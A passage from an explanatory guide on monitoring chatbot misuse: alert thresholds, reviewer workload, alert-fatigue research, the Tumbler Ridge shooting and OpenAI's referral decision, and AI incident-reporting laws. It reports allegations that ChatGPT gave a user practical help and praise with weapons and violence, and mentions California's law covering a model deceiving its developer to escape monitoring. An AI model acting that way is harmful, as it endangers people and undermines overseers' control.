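These alerts are most likely to affect professional testers. In Khilar's earlier data, harmless groups running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts set off one version of the monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as real distillation did. Khilar also simulated a more active check, which slows down a suspicious group at random times and watches whether its work moves to other accounts. This check caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also reacted to 82% to 98% of harmless teams that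 had a backup account for such problems, and it slowed down innocent users.

A company can reduce this harm by letting testers register their accounts and describe what they plan to test. It should set a higher limit for their blocked attempts but still count them, because someone could steal a tester's key. If a registered team normally has 200 blocked attempts a day on one subject and then has 200 on a different subject instead, the change justifies a phone call to the team.

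## From an alert to a decision

A user of the invented service spends an evening describing an attack on a workplace. The detector flags the conversation, and a reviewer reads it and finds it worrying. The reviewer now has to decide whether to tell anyone else.

The detection threshold determines which cases a person reviews. The escalation threshold determines which of those cases the reviewer reports to someone more senior in the company or to an outside body such as the police. Reviewing a wrongly flagged case takes about five minutes, but a mistaken report can send police officers to the home of someone who was writing a novel. A team can therefore set a low detection threshold and a much higher escalation threshold, provided it has enough people to review the flagged cases.

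OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company goes from an alert to a decision in cases involving violence. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach that leads to a ban, or pass it on for closer review. A small number of cases are investigated further using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most bans for violence involve only the company and the user.

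### Reading 2,000 flags

Reading the service's 2,000 daily flags at five minutes each takes about 167 hours, so the company would need about 29 full-time reviewers to cover all seven days of the week. Few companies would pay for this when most flags are wrong.

Suppose the service has three reviewers on duty, who together can read 288 flags a day. If they choose flags at random, which is the right way to measure precision, they will find only about 13 of the 90 harmful conversations.

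Ranking the flags by the detector's score works better. Suppose the 250 highest-scoring flags include 50 of the 90 harmful conversations. The reviewers can read all 250 and have time for 38 more. They should choose those at random from the other 1,750, because a new kind of harm will probably get low scores, and reviewers who read only the top of the ranking would never see it. The 38 random flags contain less than one harmful conversation a day on average, but about 26 in a month, enough for reviewers to see what the ranking puts too low.

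Grouping flags saves time when many have the same cause. If a developer's program sends 300 nearly identical texts in an afternoon, reading five instead of all of them cuts the review from 25 hours to 25 minutes. The reviewer should pick the five from different accounts and times, in case one of the senders is doing something else.

A better detector also reduces the review work. Kumari reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that OpenAI's new detector for images of child sexual abuse cut the number of images needing review by 48% in early internal tests, while finding about as many abusive images as before. The same improvement on the invented service would leave 1,040 flags and 87 hours of reading, and raise precision from 4.5% to 8.7%. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the result, though, and text about fraud or violence may be harder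 to classify than images.

Whatever the method, the number of flags selected for review has to stay below the number reviewers can read. If the team selects 300 a day and reads 288, the backlog after 60 days is 720 flags. A serious case added to the end of that queue waits two and a half days, so serious cases need a separate queue that reviewers always empty first.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many useless alerts may respond more slowly or stop responding, which doctors and engineers call alert fatigue. Hospitals have some of the best measurements of it. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the patient monitors in five adult intensive-care units over 31 days. The 77 beds produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671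 alarms that had signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 89% were false.

*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) used 210 hours of video to study how 36 nurses reacted to alarms, which the figures above don't show. About 87% of the clinical alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, required no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had received more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours.

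A third study looked at on-screen messages, which are closer to a reviewer's work. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to reminders. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a visit. It also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones about the same patient.

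All this evidence is observational, so some of the effect may have another cause. A nurse whose monitors sound constantly may have sicker patients and less time for each alarm. An audible alarm interrupts the nurse, while a flag waits in a queue, so the nursing results are more relevant to urgent alerts for the person on duty than to the 2,000 flags. The study of reminders somewhat supports merging repeated alerts about one account or cause. None of the three shows how many alerts a reviewer of chatbot conversations can handle.

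A team can measure its reviewers' recall by secretly adding known harmful conversations to the queue. If reviewers recognize 40 of 50 planted cases, their recall is 80%. Since the detector's recall is 90%, the service catches at most 72% of harmful conversations, even if reviewers read every flag. If reviewers recognize fewer planted cases on busy days, fatigue or haste is a likely reason.

### A sample alert rule

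A written rule settles in advance what happens after an alert, which was unclear to one of the participants in NIST's workshops. Here are two for the invented service:

| Part of the rule | A rise in a count | One worrying account |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Daily flags from developers | Blocked requests about violence against people, added up for each account and any accounts linked to it |
| Baseline | Forecast from the weekday and the number of developer conversations, on average 1,200 flags | The number that the account's traffic would normally produce |
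| Limit | 312 flags above the baseline (three standard deviations) | A fading count 10 above the baseline, or one request that names a target |
| Severity class | Serious | Possibly grave |
| Owner | The analyst on duty | The safety reviewer on duty, with a named deputy |
| Deadline | End of the next working day | Start within an hour, decide within four |
| First action | Check the number of conversations scanned and the record of releases, then read 30 flags | Read the account's full history and search for linked accounts |
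| Escalation | Head of safety, if harmful use has risen | A specialist in violence, who decides whether to tell the police |
| Review | Monthly, covering false alarms and misses | Monthly, plus a separate review of every known miss |

The owner has to be a person on a rota. If an alert goes to a whole team, everyone may assume somebody else is dealing with it. If the owner of the second alert hasn't opened it after an hour, the system should send it to the deputy.

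Reviewers start with the quickest checks. Within minutes, and before reading any conversations, they can find out whether a new detector or a counting error explains a rise in flags. If an account looks worrying, the reviewer needs its whole history because the flagged message may be the least informative part.

At the monthly review, the team uses the record of past alerts to correct the limits. Suppose the first alert went off six times in a quarter, and five of those were due to promotions that marketing hadn't announced. Raising the limit would hide real changes too, so it is better to get the promotions calendar. The team also needs a list of problems that triggered no alert, which it has to collect from user complaints, random samples, news reports and the police.

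A quarter without a true alert is a bad reason to delete a rule for an event that the team expects once in five years, though it may be a good reason to delete a rule for a common harm. The team can test a rule for a rare event by running planted examples through the detector and checking that the alert reaches its owner.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two members of her family at home. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

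In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy confirmed that an automated system detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the standard for referral at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

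The user also had a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after the shooting.

O'Leary wrote that experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had begun helping OpenAI revise its criteria several months earlier. Under the new criteria, a case can qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. The minister, Evan Solomon, replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan, and BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* quotes him asking for clarity on "how escalation thresholds are applied". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in April for the failure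 to go to the police (CP24, 2026).

The revision apparently began before the shooting, although O'Leary does not say when the new criteria took effect. A company that relaxes its escalation threshold should apply the new standard to old borderline cases as well as new ones. The Canadian government later asked OpenAI to do this for cases the company had already flagged.

Other parts of the story are allegations or press reports that no court has tested. British Columbia alleges that the reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leaders refused because the case did not meet a "higher threshold" (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A complaint for a wounded 12-year-old similarly alleges that the safety team urged managers to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). OpenAI agrees that it considered a referral, but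 its public statements don't establish who recommended what.

*ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (Mother Jones, 2026) draws on material from the user's chat history and describes repeated conversations about firearms and violence between June 2025 and February 2026. In some of them, ChatGPT reportedly gave her practical help and praise. If this is accurate, OpenAI's monitoring also failed to catch a banned user who continued these conversations for months on a second account, which is a separate problem from the June decision about escalation. A lower escalation threshold would not have helped reviewers find the second account, although a police referral in June might have made it less important.

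The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first civil suit in March 2026 (Associated Press, 2026). Families of victims sued in April, and *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 more complaints, filed on 2 September by people present at the shooting. British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September, accusing OpenAI and Altman of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. They want repayment of public costs, including a new school, and a court order requiring changes to ChatGPT.

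Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes the claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The claim may be true, but it is hard to prove. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the police already knew the user from earlier mental-health contacts. Nobody knows what they would have done with a report about her conversations.

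The central legal claim is also new. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the province relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision about a psychotherapist's duty when a patient threatens someone. No court has extended that duty to an AI company. As of September, OpenAI had not answered the substance of any of the Tumbler Ridge cases and was arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it would keep working with governments and the police. The province has since changed government, and CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that the outgoing attorney general asked the incoming premier on 19 November to continue the suit.

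### How low should the escalation threshold be?

The word "imminent" mattered in this case because the attack came about eight months after the ban. A reviewer in June 2025 who had correctly predicted the attack might still have decided that it wasn't imminent. A therapist who thinks a danger is real but distant can see the patient again next week, but a company that bans a user loses its best source of information about that person unless it can recognize their next account. This is a good argument for requiring less imminence when the company is about to ban someone.

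Another argument for a lower threshold is the size of the possible harm. Let *p* be the chance that a person will carry out an attack, *q* the chance that a report would prevent it, *H* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of a needless report. Reporting does more good than harm, roughly, when

*p* > *C* / (*qH*).

If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless report, and a report would prevent one attack in four, a company should report anyone with more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of attacking, which is far below the chance at which most people would call a threat credible and imminent.

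But very low thresholds produce many needless reports. Suppose reviewers on the invented service see 4,000 worrying cases of violence a year, and four of those people will attack someone. Under a strict standard, reviewers refer 100 cases, including two of the four. Under a broader one, they refer 1,700, including three. The extra 1,600 reports include one more attacker. By the formula, they are worthwhile if reports prevent one attack in four, since 1 in 1,600 is above the cut-off of 1 in 2,500. If reports prevent only one in ten, the cut-off rises to 1 in 1,000 and the extra reports do more harm than good. The choice of threshold therefore depends heavily on what the police can do with a report, which the company may never learn.

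A needless report can also cause harm beyond an awkward police visit. OpenAI said in February that it avoids over-enforcement because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and because reporting raises privacy concerns. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, predicted that stricter monitoring would wrongly flag more users. He pointed to parents who were caught by automatic reporting of child-abuse images after photographing their child in the bath, and to innocent people who struggled to get off no-fly lists. He doesn't oppose companies monitoring conversations and acting on them, but he wants society to decide how they do it and how much privacy users can expect.

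His examples show two kinds of error that need different remedies. A careful reviewer can recognize an innocent bath photo before anyone reports it. Someone on a no-fly list needs a way to correct the record afterwards, and a person whom a company has reported to the police may not know who made the report.

Some users also worry about confidentiality. Futurism quoted a public defender who asked what police reporting would mean for lawyers who use AI on their cases. It also noted that Altman had called for the kind of privacy people have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. If people with violent thoughts stop talking to a chatbot because the company might report them, some will lose a source of help and the company will lose a warning sign. How often this happens is unknown.

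OpenAI has since disclosed more referrals, though only as a total. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's own count for July to September, a little over two a day. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not give an earlier figure for comparison, the countries involved or the number of arrests, so we can't tell from the total whether the threshold is now lower or whether most referrals were justified.

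OpenAI linked to two news reports as support. In one, the authorities accused a farmer in Brazil of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil. The man, who denies guilt, spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so OpenAI probably made the referral before the quarter it was meant to illustrate. His lawyer also says OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Whether or not that is true, a referral should include both sides of a conversation, since the replies may show that the user was writing fiction or that the model introduced the idea.

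OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures. The most useful information for this question would be how many worrying cases it reviewed, how many it referred to the police, and what the police concluded about each referral.

A company can respond to an alert in ways that fall between doing nothing and calling the police. OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when reviewers find signs of acute distress, and in April it announced a similar feature for adults who choose a trusted contact. A specialist can also keep a case open after a ban and look for the person's next account. These steps harm an innocent user much less than a police visit would, so the threshold for them can be lower, but they would be inadequate for someone with a weapon and a named target.

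### When the law requires a report

New laws on advanced AI require companies to report some incidents to the authorities, but under most of them, the reporting deadline starts only after something has gone badly wrong.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that depend on the harm. Article 73 of the Act separately covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

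California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which include deaths or injuries caused by theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's RAISE Act, after its final amendments, largely follows these definitions but has a shorter deadline for reporting them. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date.

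| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but the underlying duty has applied since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system learns of a serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
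| California SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these rules would have required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025, even if all of them had been in force in Canada. The user's conversations were worrying, but no incident had occurred. California's 24-hour rule mentions imminent danger but applies only after a critical safety incident. OpenAI's privacy policy let the company decide whether to share the user's data with the authorities to protect the public.

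The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer. Its Article 18 requires hosting services to inform the police promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. It is debatable whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service. In Canada, British Columbia's then premier, David Eby, said in March that OpenAI would join the province in calling for a national reporting standard.

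Mandatory reporting is easiest when reviewers can identify what they must report without predicting anyone's behaviour. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026, hundreds of times the quarterly number of police referrals over violence. A reviewer can usually tell whether an image is abusive by looking at it, but cannot tell with the same certainty, however much they read, whether someone will commit a murder.

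The event that starts each reporting deadline also affects what a team should record. Suppose a detector flags a serious incident on day 1, a reviewer reads the flag on day 4, and the company confirms the incident on day 9. New York's 72 hours, counted from confirmation, would end on day 12. California's 15 days would end on day 19 if discovery means the first reading, and on day 24 if it means confirmation. The team should record all three times and ask its lawyers which one starts each deadline. It should also set its own deadline for confirming an incident, because a slow investigation postpones any legal deadline that runs from the company's own conclusion.
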